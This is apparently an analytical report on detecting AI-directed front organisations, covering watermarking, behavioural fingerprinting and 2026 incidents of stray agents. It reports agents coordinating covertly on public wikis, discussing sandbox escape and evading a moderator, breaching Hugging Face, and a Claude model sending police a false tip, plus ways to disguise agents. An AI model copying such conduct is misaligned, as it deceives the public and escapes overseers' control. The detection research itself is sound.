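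The duty exempts very short texts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, cites a co-chair of the code's drafting who put the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which is longer than most social media posts. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) also exempt proofreading, computer code, an agent's private reasoning, its web requests and messages that only other machines will read. So if the AI in the example instructs another AI to pay the lobbying group's rent, neither the instruction nor the payment needs a mark.

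Organisations that publish AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it. The European Commission notes an exception for text that a human has reviewed and that is subject to editorial responsibility. The lobbying group could probably qualify for this exception by having its director read and approve each press release, even if the AI had decided what the release should argue.

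None of this binds an AI willing to break the law. If it runs an open-weight model on the server company's chips, it controls how the model picks its words and can leave out the watermark.

### What a correct result leaves open

Suppose a country has 10,000 firms, of which 5 are AI-directed fronts. All 5 fronts send out AI-written text, and so do half of the other firms. A detector that made no mistakes would flag about 5,000 firms, including the 5 fronts. A flag would therefore raise the chance that a firm is a front from 0.05 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This gain will shrink as more honest firms use AI.

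A negative result is no more conclusive. The AI might tell a director to oppose the bill and suggest three arguments, but leave the wording to them. Every detector would then correctly classify the director's letter as human-written. The Russian campaign's recruits in Latin America apparently wrote much of their own material too. Better detectors won't solve this problem because they examine a text's wording, while *AI direction* concerns who decided that someone should write it.

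Text detection therefore belongs with the evidence that software produces an activity. It also has narrower uses, such as contradicting a claim of human authorship. If the lobbying group assures the committee that 300 residents wrote their letters unaided, a strong watermark in most of the letters would be good evidence that the assurance is false. One marked letter would prove much less. Anthropic points out that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and a resident might have used Claude to translate a letter. Light proofreading would leave little or no trace, so it couldn't explain a strong mark throughout a long letter.

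Detection can also help to link texts. A shared watermark is weak evidence that two firms have a common controller, since a large AI company has millions of customers. A simultaneous change of watermark would be stronger evidence. If all four organisations' letters carried one company's watermark until the second week of March and another's from then on, investigators would have reason to look for a common cause, though the organisations might have switched independently because of a price rise. Mistakes introduced by humanizers could be stronger evidence still. If two supposedly unconnected organisations both quoted the same non-existent witness, they would have difficulty explaining it as a coincidence.

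Investigators can use a watermark to work out which AI company to approach, without having to recognise the model by its style. The watermark doesn't identify the customer, but the company may have account records and logs. The morning messages would be the best text to test, if a director were willing to hand them over. A watermark in them would not disprove the story about a wealthy investor, because investors use AI to write messages too, but it would give investigators a reason to ask the AI company who, if anyone, had told the model what to write.

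## Can behaviour show that one AI acts through many entities?

An AI that runs its own open-weight model can leave out the watermark, but it may still behave in recognisable ways. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a pattern of timing, choices or wording stable enough to identify the system that produced it. So far, researchers have taken such fingerprints mainly from AI agents that browse websites or break into servers. If this also worked on firms, an investigator might notice that the three companies and the lobbying group in the example behave like one system, without tracing money between them.

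An agent's language model and its *harness* can each leave a fingerprint. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a control loop. It determines, for instance, whether the model receives a web page as a picture or as text, and how long a command may run.

### How to take a fingerprint

The procedure is similar for every kind of evidence. Researchers run known systems many times, turn each run into a list of numbers and store the typical numbers for each system. They then look for the system whose typical numbers best match those of an unlabelled run.

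Any website can record what a visitor does and when. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a script on web pages to record every click, scroll and keystroke. They reduced each visit to 41 numbers, including the delay before the first action, the average pause between clicks and the number of times the agent changed direction while scrolling, and found that the pauses were the most informative.

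Choices can also help identify the model behind an agent. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) ask agents multiple-choice questions that have several reasonable answers. When asked 20 times for a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always picked red and Claude Sonnet 5 always picked blue. Most preferences are less consistent, so the method stores the probability that each model gives each answer. Suppose model X picks red 90 per cent of the time and model Y 30 per cent, and on another question X picks the cat 60 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent. If an agent picks red and the cat, the probability of those answers is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under X and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 under Y, so they favour X by nine to one. Ten independent answers that each favoured X by three to one would together favour it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to one.

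In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) use wording to match an agent to a known model. They count the strings of two to five characters in the agent's prose, giving common strings less weight, and find the model whose earlier writing has the highest cosine similarity to the result. They call a model's pattern of strings its "accent".

Network traces can be informative even when messages are encrypted, because encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of the packets. If an agent generates an image, for example, an observer sees a little data, a wait and then a large burst. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to tell 50 agents apart with 86.7 per cent accuracy. The observer has to be on the connection between the user and the agent, as an internet provider would be. In the example of the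 four organisations, a provider might notice that encrypted messages reach all four within the same minute each morning. That would suggest a common sender, but the sender could be a wealthy investor rather than an AI.

### The model or the harness?

Studies in this field often report an *F1 score*, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). If a classifier finds 60 per cent of a model's visits (recall), and 80 per cent of the visits it assigns to that model are correct (precision), its F1 score is 0.96 / 1.4, or 69 per cent.

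Lugoloobi and colleagues had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and fill shopping baskets on Amazon. The average F1 scores for identifying the model were between 73 and 79 per cent across four sets of tasks, far better than guessing, which would be right about 7 per cent of the time. Individual models scored from 45 to 97 per cent, and the abstract's figure of up to 96 per cent is for one model on one set of tasks. The score fell as the list of candidates grew, from about 97 per cent with two models to between 74 and 78 per cent with all 14.

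The fingerprints depended heavily on the conditions in which the researchers took them.

| Difference between training and test | Models | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 73–79% |
| Another set of tasks on the same website | 14 | 41–56% |
| Another website | 14 | 26–30% |
| None | 6 | 80–83% |
| Another harness | 6 | 10–21% |
| Training covers both harnesses | 6 | 74–81% |

Guessing among six models would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so a classifier trained on one harness was practically useless on the other. Training on both harnesses solved most of the problem. When the researchers changed only the software serving three of the models, the F1 score was still 83 to 84 per cent. An investigator would therefore need sample runs from every harness a suspect might use. Otherwise, an AI that ran each of its fronts through a different harness could look like four different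 models.

An agent's harness, the software around its model, can be easier to recognise than the model itself. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agent systems to a test website 30 times each and compared them with human visitors and traditional crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk. A simple classifier that combined request timing, two kinds of network data and behaviour on the page identified every group with 100 per cent accuracy. Three of the six systems ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have relied on differences in their harnesses to tell those three apart.

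Some of these differences look like accidents of programming. One system, Browser Use, labelled 89 per cent of its requests in ways that no ordinary browser would. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were almost indistinguishable at the network level, but differed in how they used the mouse and keyboard. An update could remove many such clues. The perfect score also comes from a single website, where every agent followed the same instructions and the classifier had already seen every type of visitor. A website owner can't infer from it how many ordinary customers the method would mistake for agents.

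Pasquini and colleagues identified harnesses by setting agents to attack decoy servers. One decoy kept a request waiting for 150 seconds to see whether and when the harness would give up. It also leaked different kinds of passwords and access tokens, because some harnesses mask parts of them before the model sees them. If an agent later tried to log in with a masked version, this revealed which harness it was using. The researchers wrote rules based on such signs before the test, and the rules picked the right one of four harnesses in 92 per cent of runs. However, Claude Opus 5 was the only model tested in one of the four, Claude Code, so the model's behaviour may have helped to identify that harness.

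### Strangers and disguises

All these results come from closed-set tests, in which the classifier has been trained on every model it has to identify. To test their classifier on unfamiliar models, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and checked whether the classifier rated that model's visits as unfamiliar. Most AUC scores were above 0.60 and the best was 0.84, where guessing would score 0.5. The score for Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data, was only 0.38 on one set of shopping tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate its visits as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on.

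Yan and colleagues did better, with a method that named the right one of 25 models 99.0 per cent of the time from 10 answers. When they removed five models from the list and asked 30 questions, it identified the removed models as unknown 89.9 per cent of the time and still named the known models correctly 94.7 per cent of the time. The method has an advantage because the investigator chooses questions on which models disagree, while a website operator can only observe what the agent happens to click.

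The method also works through real agent software. Across 28 combinations of four agents and seven models, it identified the model correctly 94.1 per cent of the time with 10 answers and 99.7 per cent with 30. Accuracy still depended on the agent software, though. In OpenClaw, the method recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67 per cent of the time with 10 answers, possibly because OpenClaw warns its model not to trust outside content. The questions appear as a security check that the agent must pass to get what it came for. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that agents might refuse or give misleading answers once they know about the test. In the example, a human director could answer the questions himself.

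Disguising an agent's behaviour can work until the classifier is retrained. Random pauses between actions made Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier much less accurate. It largely recovered after they retrained it on delayed visits, because it could rely more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. In another test, they told four models to follow the same shopping procedure step by step. The classifier's F1 score fell from 92 to 44 per cent, then rose to 96 per cent after retraining. But retraining requires labelled examples of the disguised system, which researchers can produce but an investigator looking for an unknown AI may not have.

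An AI could disguise itself more simply by giving a false name, because most of Pasquini and colleagues' success in identifying models depended on agents that named themselves. Two of their decoys required visitors to state which model they were running and to write short work records, such as a plan for undoing a change, before they could obtain passwords and keys. The researchers correctly identified which of 15 models was running in 90 to 92 per cent of runs when they used both the names and the prose, but in only 36 to 54 per cent when they used the prose alone.

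They then told six models to give a particular false name to anyone who asked.

| Method | No instruction to lie | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Use only the prose | 81% | 77% |
| Trust any valid name, otherwise use the prose | 100% | 8% |
| Trust a name only if it is on the list of known models, otherwise use the prose | 100% | 79% |

The agents gave false model names but kept their recognisable styles, which is good evidence that a simple lie doesn't hide a model. However, the test was easy in two respects. The classifier had already seen the same models, harnesses and tasks, which probably explains why classifying by prose worked better here than in the main experiment. The false names also all belonged to models that were not on the researchers' list, and an agent that used a listed model's name would have defeated the last method.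 The researchers did not ask the agents to change how they wrote, and an AI that knew about the method presumably would.

### Who directs an account?

Identifying the model doesn't show who decides what it does, a question Ning Li examines in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Each agent on Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, had a human owner who could tell it what to post. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Within days of the launch, agents appeared to have founded a religion and were publishing manifestos against humanity, which many people took as a sign of spontaneous machine behaviour.

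Li's method relies on how OpenClaw, the harness that Moltbook's agents used, schedules their activity. It wakes each agent at scheduled intervals of at least four hours to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent running without intervention should therefore post fairly regularly, and an owner who keeps intervening should make its posting less regular. Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Here are two invented accounts that post equally often.

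| Account | Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Irregular | 0.2, 0.3, 14.0, 1.0, 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.24 | 1.31 |

Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other accounts, 82 per cent of the total, had too few posts to classify.

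The measure is sensible, but the thresholds are hard to justify. Suppose an unsupervised agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is √(1 − *p*). If it posts half the times it wakes, it scores 0.71 and falls into the middle group. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. Random skipping can't push a score above 1.0, although changing the schedule can. A person who told an agent to post at lunchtime every day would also produce an account that looked autonomous.

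Li had no set of accounts for which anyone knew whether a human was giving the orders, so the study relies on an accident. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when the site came back on 3 February, every agent had to log in again with new credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent "overall". Li concludes that the agents under human control returned first and that the classification therefore measures something real.

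This test is weaker than it looks. The 36.9 per cent doesn't match the 54.8 per cent that the same study gives for irregular accounts, and Li doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version of the study, which covered ten days instead of fourteen. Using 54.8 per cent shrinks the gap from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large. But Li writes elsewhere that the scheduled agents resumed posting before the human operators did, which is the opposite conclusion. And if every agent needed new credentials, an agent's early return may only show that its owner was paying attention.

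The outage could also have created some of the irregularity. Li describes it as lasting 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation of 0. If one 68-hour gap interrupts 20 such intervals, the coefficient rises to about 1.9, and Li's method would class the account as human-influenced. Li's description of the calculation includes no correction for this. Accounts that posted both before the outage and soon after it would be especially likely to look irregular, whoever was directing them.

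Other signs of human involvement did not support the classification either. Li checked whether irregular accounts used more promotional language or phrases suggesting they had completed an assigned task, and found no significant association. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 both for this language and for the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li interprets this as evidence that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence, but it is equally consistent with timing not measuring human influence at all.

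Regular timing is therefore reasonable evidence that software is following a schedule, but it doesn't establish *AI direction*. An owner can set an agent's personality and goals in a file and then leave it alone for a month. The agent would post at regular times while still working for its owner.

The study has better evidence that some accounts were linked. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all of them on one day. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent programs watching the same feed might also comment close together, but these four typically commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, so such short gaps would be unlikely if they were independent. Analysing their wording would not have exposed them, because their comments were more varied than those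 of ordinary accounts.

### A shared model is not a shared controller

Suppose an investigator had a perfect fingerprinting method and found that all four organisations used the same model in the same harness. This wouldn't show that one AI was acting through them, because unrelated firms can also share a model and harness. If five models had market shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the chance that two unrelated firms used the same one would be 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1², or 22.5 per cent. Among 10,000 firms there are about 50 million pairs, so some 11 million pairs would match by chance, compared with the six pairs among the four organisations.

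Unrelated firms that share a model may also act alike, as the ordinary channels did in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram. If two copies of one model read the same news about electricity prices, they may recommend the same supplier in the same week.

Even if two firms make the same unusual choice, that doesn't prove they use the same model, because different models often make the same mistakes, known as *correlated errors*. When Pasquini and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, 13 of the models falsely gave the name of the same retired version of Claude at least once, without any instruction to lie. Models can also share preferences. Yan and colleagues asked four models from different developers to name the most iconic animal of Africa, and each chose the lion in all 20 attempts. So if two firms quote the same wrong figure, the investigator should first find out how often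 other models produce it.

The reverse mistake is also possible. If a single controller used one model for the trading company and another for the lobbying group, the models' fingerprints would suggest two separate systems.

An investigator can tell a shared controller from a shared model only with evidence that something passed between the firms or that one firm's actions depended on another's. The 12-second gaps on Moltbook are an example of such evidence.

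| Observation | Unrelated firms, same model | One controller |
|---|---|---|
| Similar decisions after public news | Likely | Likely |
| A change of model in the same week | Possible after a price rise or a new release | Likely if the controller switches them together |
| One firm acts on something that only another was told | Requires a leak | Likely |
| Firms that could compete never bid for the same contract | Unlikely over many contracts | Likely if the controller divides the work |
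| One firm repeatedly loses money to help another | Very unlikely | Possible |

The most direct test uses private information, because an investigator can control who receives it. A cooperative landlord could offer an unadvertised building only to the server company. If the software company asked about the same building two days later, the two firms would probably be sharing information. An estate agent's leak might explain one such enquiry, but it would be hard to explain several, each about a different building, that way. The investigator would still have to find out who was passing the information on, since human owners also share tips between their companies.

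The investigator could compare the four organisations with independent firms in the same industry that use the same model and harness, measuring how similar the decisions within each group are after the same public events. The four would stand out only if they resembled one another more than the independent firms did. If the model runs on a commercial service, the provider's records could also show whether one customer account pays for all four.

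### Company decisions

None of these studies tested a fingerprint on company decisions, such as whom to hire or what to bid for a contract. The earlier work that Pasquini and colleagues review covers agents that write code, browse the web or attack computers, but not agents that run firms. It is quite possible that nobody has run such a test.

The available results suggest that it would be difficult to show from behaviour that one AI acts through many entities. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier had an average F1 score of 27 per cent after 10 actions on a web page, 56 per cent after 50 and 72 per cent after 100. If outsiders learned of three important decisions a month, they would need almost three years to observe 100. A decision to close a depot may reveal more than a mouse click, but nobody has measured how much more.

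Human directors also obscure most of the evidence. In the example, they sign the contracts and make the telephone calls, so outsiders mostly see the directors' timing. The AI's wording survives only where the directors copy it, and only someone who can monitor the connection can see its network traces. An investigator would have a better chance where the AI deals with outsiders directly, for example if it fills in the forms on a government agency's website for bidders. The agency could ask each bidder for several short explanations in its own words, much as the decoy servers did, and compare the answers.

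Researchers would need to test such a comparison on firms whose controllers they already knew before anyone relied on it. The test should include several firms run by one AI, independent firms that use the same model, and firms where people make the decisions. Simulated companies in an artificial market would be a cheap way to start, but their directors would have to be real people, since an AI playing a director might add its own patterns to the company's behaviour.

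## How were stray AI agents traced from outside in 2026?

The researchers who tested fingerprinting methods ran the agents themselves. But in three incidents in 2026, AI agents left traces on systems whose owners had not been told to expect them. In the longest, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki as a message board for weeks before anyone outside the company realised what they were.

### Messages on a dormant wiki

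DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking programmers. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that it isn't in Germany, although most news reports called it a German website. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

In May 2026, AI agents began to post on a public wiki. OpenAI had apparently given them a timed test that involved looking up facts online, and they used the wiki to share answers with one another. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, four researchers connected with the Nightingale collective, later worked out what had happened. The dates below come from Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI and the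 Wiki Incident*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents post on DseWiki for the first time |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backups whose names begin with "ZZZ" |
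| 21–22 June | Visitors arrive from OpenAI's internet addresses |
| 22 June | The posts stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| Late August | The researchers discover the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |

Estimates of the total range from 13,400 to about 18,000 posts, perhaps because people counted different things.

The moderator of an old German wiki noticed a sudden flood of odd posts after nine days, took them for spam, as such posts usually are, and spent hours deleting them. Almost three months later, an outsider recognised the posts as the work of AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* therefore isn't quite right in reporting that nobody noticed until late August.

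After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the researchers began looking for others that might be active elsewhere on the internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to leave messages on, and its suggestions included early wikis. The moderator had deleted pages that held evidence, but the researchers could rebuild them from the wiki's edit history.

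### How good was the evidence?

The speed of the edits is the easiest clue to judge. A site that used to get about two edits a year was getting 13,000 a week, or one every 47 seconds, day and night. Software must have made most of them. But a simple spam program could post just as fast, so speed alone does not indicate a language model.

The content of the posts is better evidence that AI agents wrote them. The agents noticed the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and named their backups so that they would come last, which a spam program is unlikely to have done. They also concentrated on narrow technical questions of the kind AI companies use to train and test models, and they called themselves and each other agents.

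The agents also gave themselves names. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names. About half suggested a connection with OpenAI, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that broke the story. Examples include "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26".

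Anyone can type such a name, and in laboratory tests, models have misnamed themselves without being told to lie. A hoax is still unlikely, because a hoaxer would presumably want an audience and this site had almost none.

Repeated phrases and questions were good evidence that many of the posts were linked, but they didn't identify the company behind them. If two AI companies gave their models the same test, their agents might well ask the same obscure questions.

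The researchers told Seetharaman and Satter that public server logs linked much of the editing activity to internet addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other organisations, so the addresses were consistent with OpenAI but not enough to identify it as the source.

The best evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was that visitors from its IP addresses came to the site on 21 and 22 June, just before the posts stopped. If the posts stopped because OpenAI intervened, the agents were almost certainly its own, since it could hardly have switched off an impostor's agents. The visits alone would prove little, because a company might well send somebody to look at a site where impostors were using its name.

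The posts may instead have stopped because the test ended that day, or because the agents gave up on a site whose moderator kept deleting their pages. They also didn't stop completely. Agents returned to DseWiki on 1 July and were still editing a chemistry wiki that month. Seetharaman and Satter add that the researchers saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, which strengthens the link to the company but doesn't explain why the posts stopped.

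The clues were strong evidence that AI agents wrote the posts and that OpenAI ran them. It is harder to establish whose aims the agents served. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted them to behave like this, which is plausible because some posts discussed how to get around the company's restrictions and avoid detection. But the agents chose only their methods and were still trying to complete a task that people had set, so this was not *AI direction* in the full sense.

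The agents' messages to one another were on a public website, where the investigators could read them. Investigators would not have this advantage against a front. In the example of the four organisations, the equivalent would be finding the AI's morning messages to its directors posted in public.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI at first neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were its own. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not had a chance to review. According to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026), the spokesperson would not say whether the agents came from OpenAI or when the company had learned of them. Yet the company told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, which would have been difficult to know without knowing something about who ran the agents.

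The next day, 5 September, OpenAI confirmed the researchers' attribution, acknowledging that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly. It called the episode the "wiki incident" and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. CTech notes that OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited.

People disagree about when OpenAI learned of the incident. Two unnamed people told Reuters that its officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Mowshowitz argues from the June visits that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack, and accuses it of a cover-up because it left the wiki out of both its technical report of 26 August and its reply to a congressional letter on 31 August. The visits are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI looked at the wiki in June, but they don't show how much that person understood or whom they told.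 OpenAI denied a separate claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders still depend on the company's willingness to report.

### The search for more sites

The researchers published their data with their report, and others began using it within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

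Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that many of them looked for three things:

- strings of text that also appeared on DseWiki at around the same time
- the same or similar usernames
- attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa

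Some investigators also traced activity to Azure addresses. A long string shared by two agents is the strongest of these clues, because unrelated agents would be unlikely to produce it by chance. A shared question about Iowa is weaker, since the agents may only have been taking the same test.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. These counts overlap because most investigators had found the same core set of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners. All the investigators who spoke to Reuters said there were more than ten sites, but Reuters could not verify every one. Von Arx cautioned that every estimate was incomplete.

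Many of the sites were obscure, and the traces on them were often small. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. On simple text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on the Iowa question. A public page of visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, and recorded their queries for crime data.

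Axios reported on 10 September that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German-language wiki. The volunteers could read what the agents wrote but could not see who was running them. The owners of several small sites did not reply to Reuters, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

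Publishing the data also made later discoveries less reliable, because from 4 September anyone could copy the agents' names and phrases into a new post. A find is therefore much stronger evidence if the website's own records date it to before the report appeared. Investigators of fronts would face the same trade-off, since publishing a fingerprint helps others search for it but also makes it easier to forge.

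These searches were also limited because a search for names and phrases from DseWiki will mostly find the same group of agents. Agents from another company, with different habits, could have used a different wiki without matching any of those names or phrases.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had the same difficulty investigating its own sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation focused on OpenAI's agents. On 5 October the foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits, none of them on pages that general readers would see. It also reported heavy automated traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) adds that agents had tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool. The foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents, which is sensible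 caution because a search focused on one company's agents is more likely to find those agents than others.

### Hugging Face found an AI but not its owner

According to Mowshowitz's timeline, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week or early the next. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had used its own AI tools to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened.

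The disclosure didn't name the model or its operator. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said the breach occurred during a model evaluation.

Hugging Face could therefore tell from its own systems that an AI had carried out the attack, but it learned whose AI it was from the operator. The wiki researchers had much less access to the agents' activity, yet they named OpenAI before it acknowledged the agents. The main reason is probably that the wiki agents used OpenAI's name so often.

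The breach also prompted an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but the review didn't cover the wiki. It focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation (METR, 2026). Even a thorough review can miss a related incident if the period it covers starts too late.

### The false tip to the police

In the third case, nobody outside Anthropic found anything. On 18 July, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page with a form for witnesses.

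Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the false tip from Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

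The tip went into the police records, marked as spam, and never reached an investigator. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

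The police probably could not have detected the AI by themselves. They had a few vague sentences that a mistaken witness or a time-waster might have sent. The reference to a missing description was a reason to doubt the tip, but people make that sort of mistake too. A text detector would not have settled the matter, since a real witness might also use a chatbot. The spam filter kept the false tip away from investigators, but it could not show whether a person or an AI had sent it.

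Anthropic's logs did contain the answer, which supports the earlier point that a provider's records may be the best evidence available. But the company took more than two months to find it, and even a complete record doesn't help outsiders if nobody reads the relevant part.

### Why the delays differed

| | DseWiki | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 24 May | About 9 July | 18 July |
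| Someone recognised an AI | Late August | By 16 July | 28 September |
| The public learned whose AI it was | 4 September | 21 July | 9 October |
| Days from start to public attribution | 103 | 12 | 83 |
| Who first named the operator publicly | Outside researchers | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Hugging Face recognised an AI fastest. It had the most reason to look, because the intruder was inside its own systems, and it had the means to investigate. The wiki relied on a volunteer moderator, and the police had one message, sent through a form that anybody could fill in. How soon outsiders recognised the agents seems to have depended at least as much on who was watching as on how well the agents hid.

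The wiki agents did not hide well. Some discussed avoiding detection, but many used OpenAI's name and all posted publicly. They had no bank accounts, employees or human directors to speak for them. An AI that took modest care could have avoided leaving most of the clues that led the researchers to OpenAI.

Like the North Korean schemes, these are only the cases that somebody eventually found, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate. They show that outsiders can miss even careless agents for months, and that a small group can find them without special access once it has an idea of where to look.

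Of the three cases, the police tip most resembles the work of a front, because the AI wrote as though it were a human witness. No outsider identified it. A single message is harder to spot than thousands, but a legislator who received one letter from the lobbying group would be in much the same position as the Philadelphia police.

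## Can weak signals be combined when AI-run fronts are rare?

The Philadelphia police had one weak clue, but someone investigating the lobbying group might have ten, such as that an intermediary pays its rent, its letters contain watermarks, and it changed AI models in the same week as three other firms. How much the clues prove together depends on how rare fronts are and whether one innocent cause could explain several of the clues.

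### Two tests on a million firms

Suppose a country has a million firms, 100 of them secretly run by AIs, and a test catches 90 per cent of these fronts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest firms. Nobody has shown that any test of companies is this good. It would flag 90 fronts and 9,999 honest firms, so fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged firms would be fronts. The table shows what happens if investigators add more tests that are equally accurate and make mistakes independently of one another.

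| Tests that flag the firm | Fronts | Honest firms | Share that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The price of the third test is that 27 of the 100 fronts escape.

Real tests are seldom independent. For example, a test for AI-written documents and a test for decisions made at machine speed may both flag an honest florist who lets an AI handle all her letters and orders. The next table shows how much such firms affect the results.

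| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Honest firms that fail both | Share of firms failing both that are fronts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |

Investigators can reduce this overlap by pairing tests whose positive results have different innocent explanations. For example, heavy use of AI might explain the florist's letters but not why a stranger pays her rent.

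### Adding up the evidence

Most evidence is a matter of degree, and investigators can weigh it with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the firm is a front divided by the probability of seeing it if the firm is honest. For the test above, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. Investigators multiply the odds that a firm is a front by this ratio to get the updated odds. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. One flag raises them to 90 to 9,999, and a second, independent flag raises them to 8,100 to 9,999, which is the same 45 per cent probability as before.

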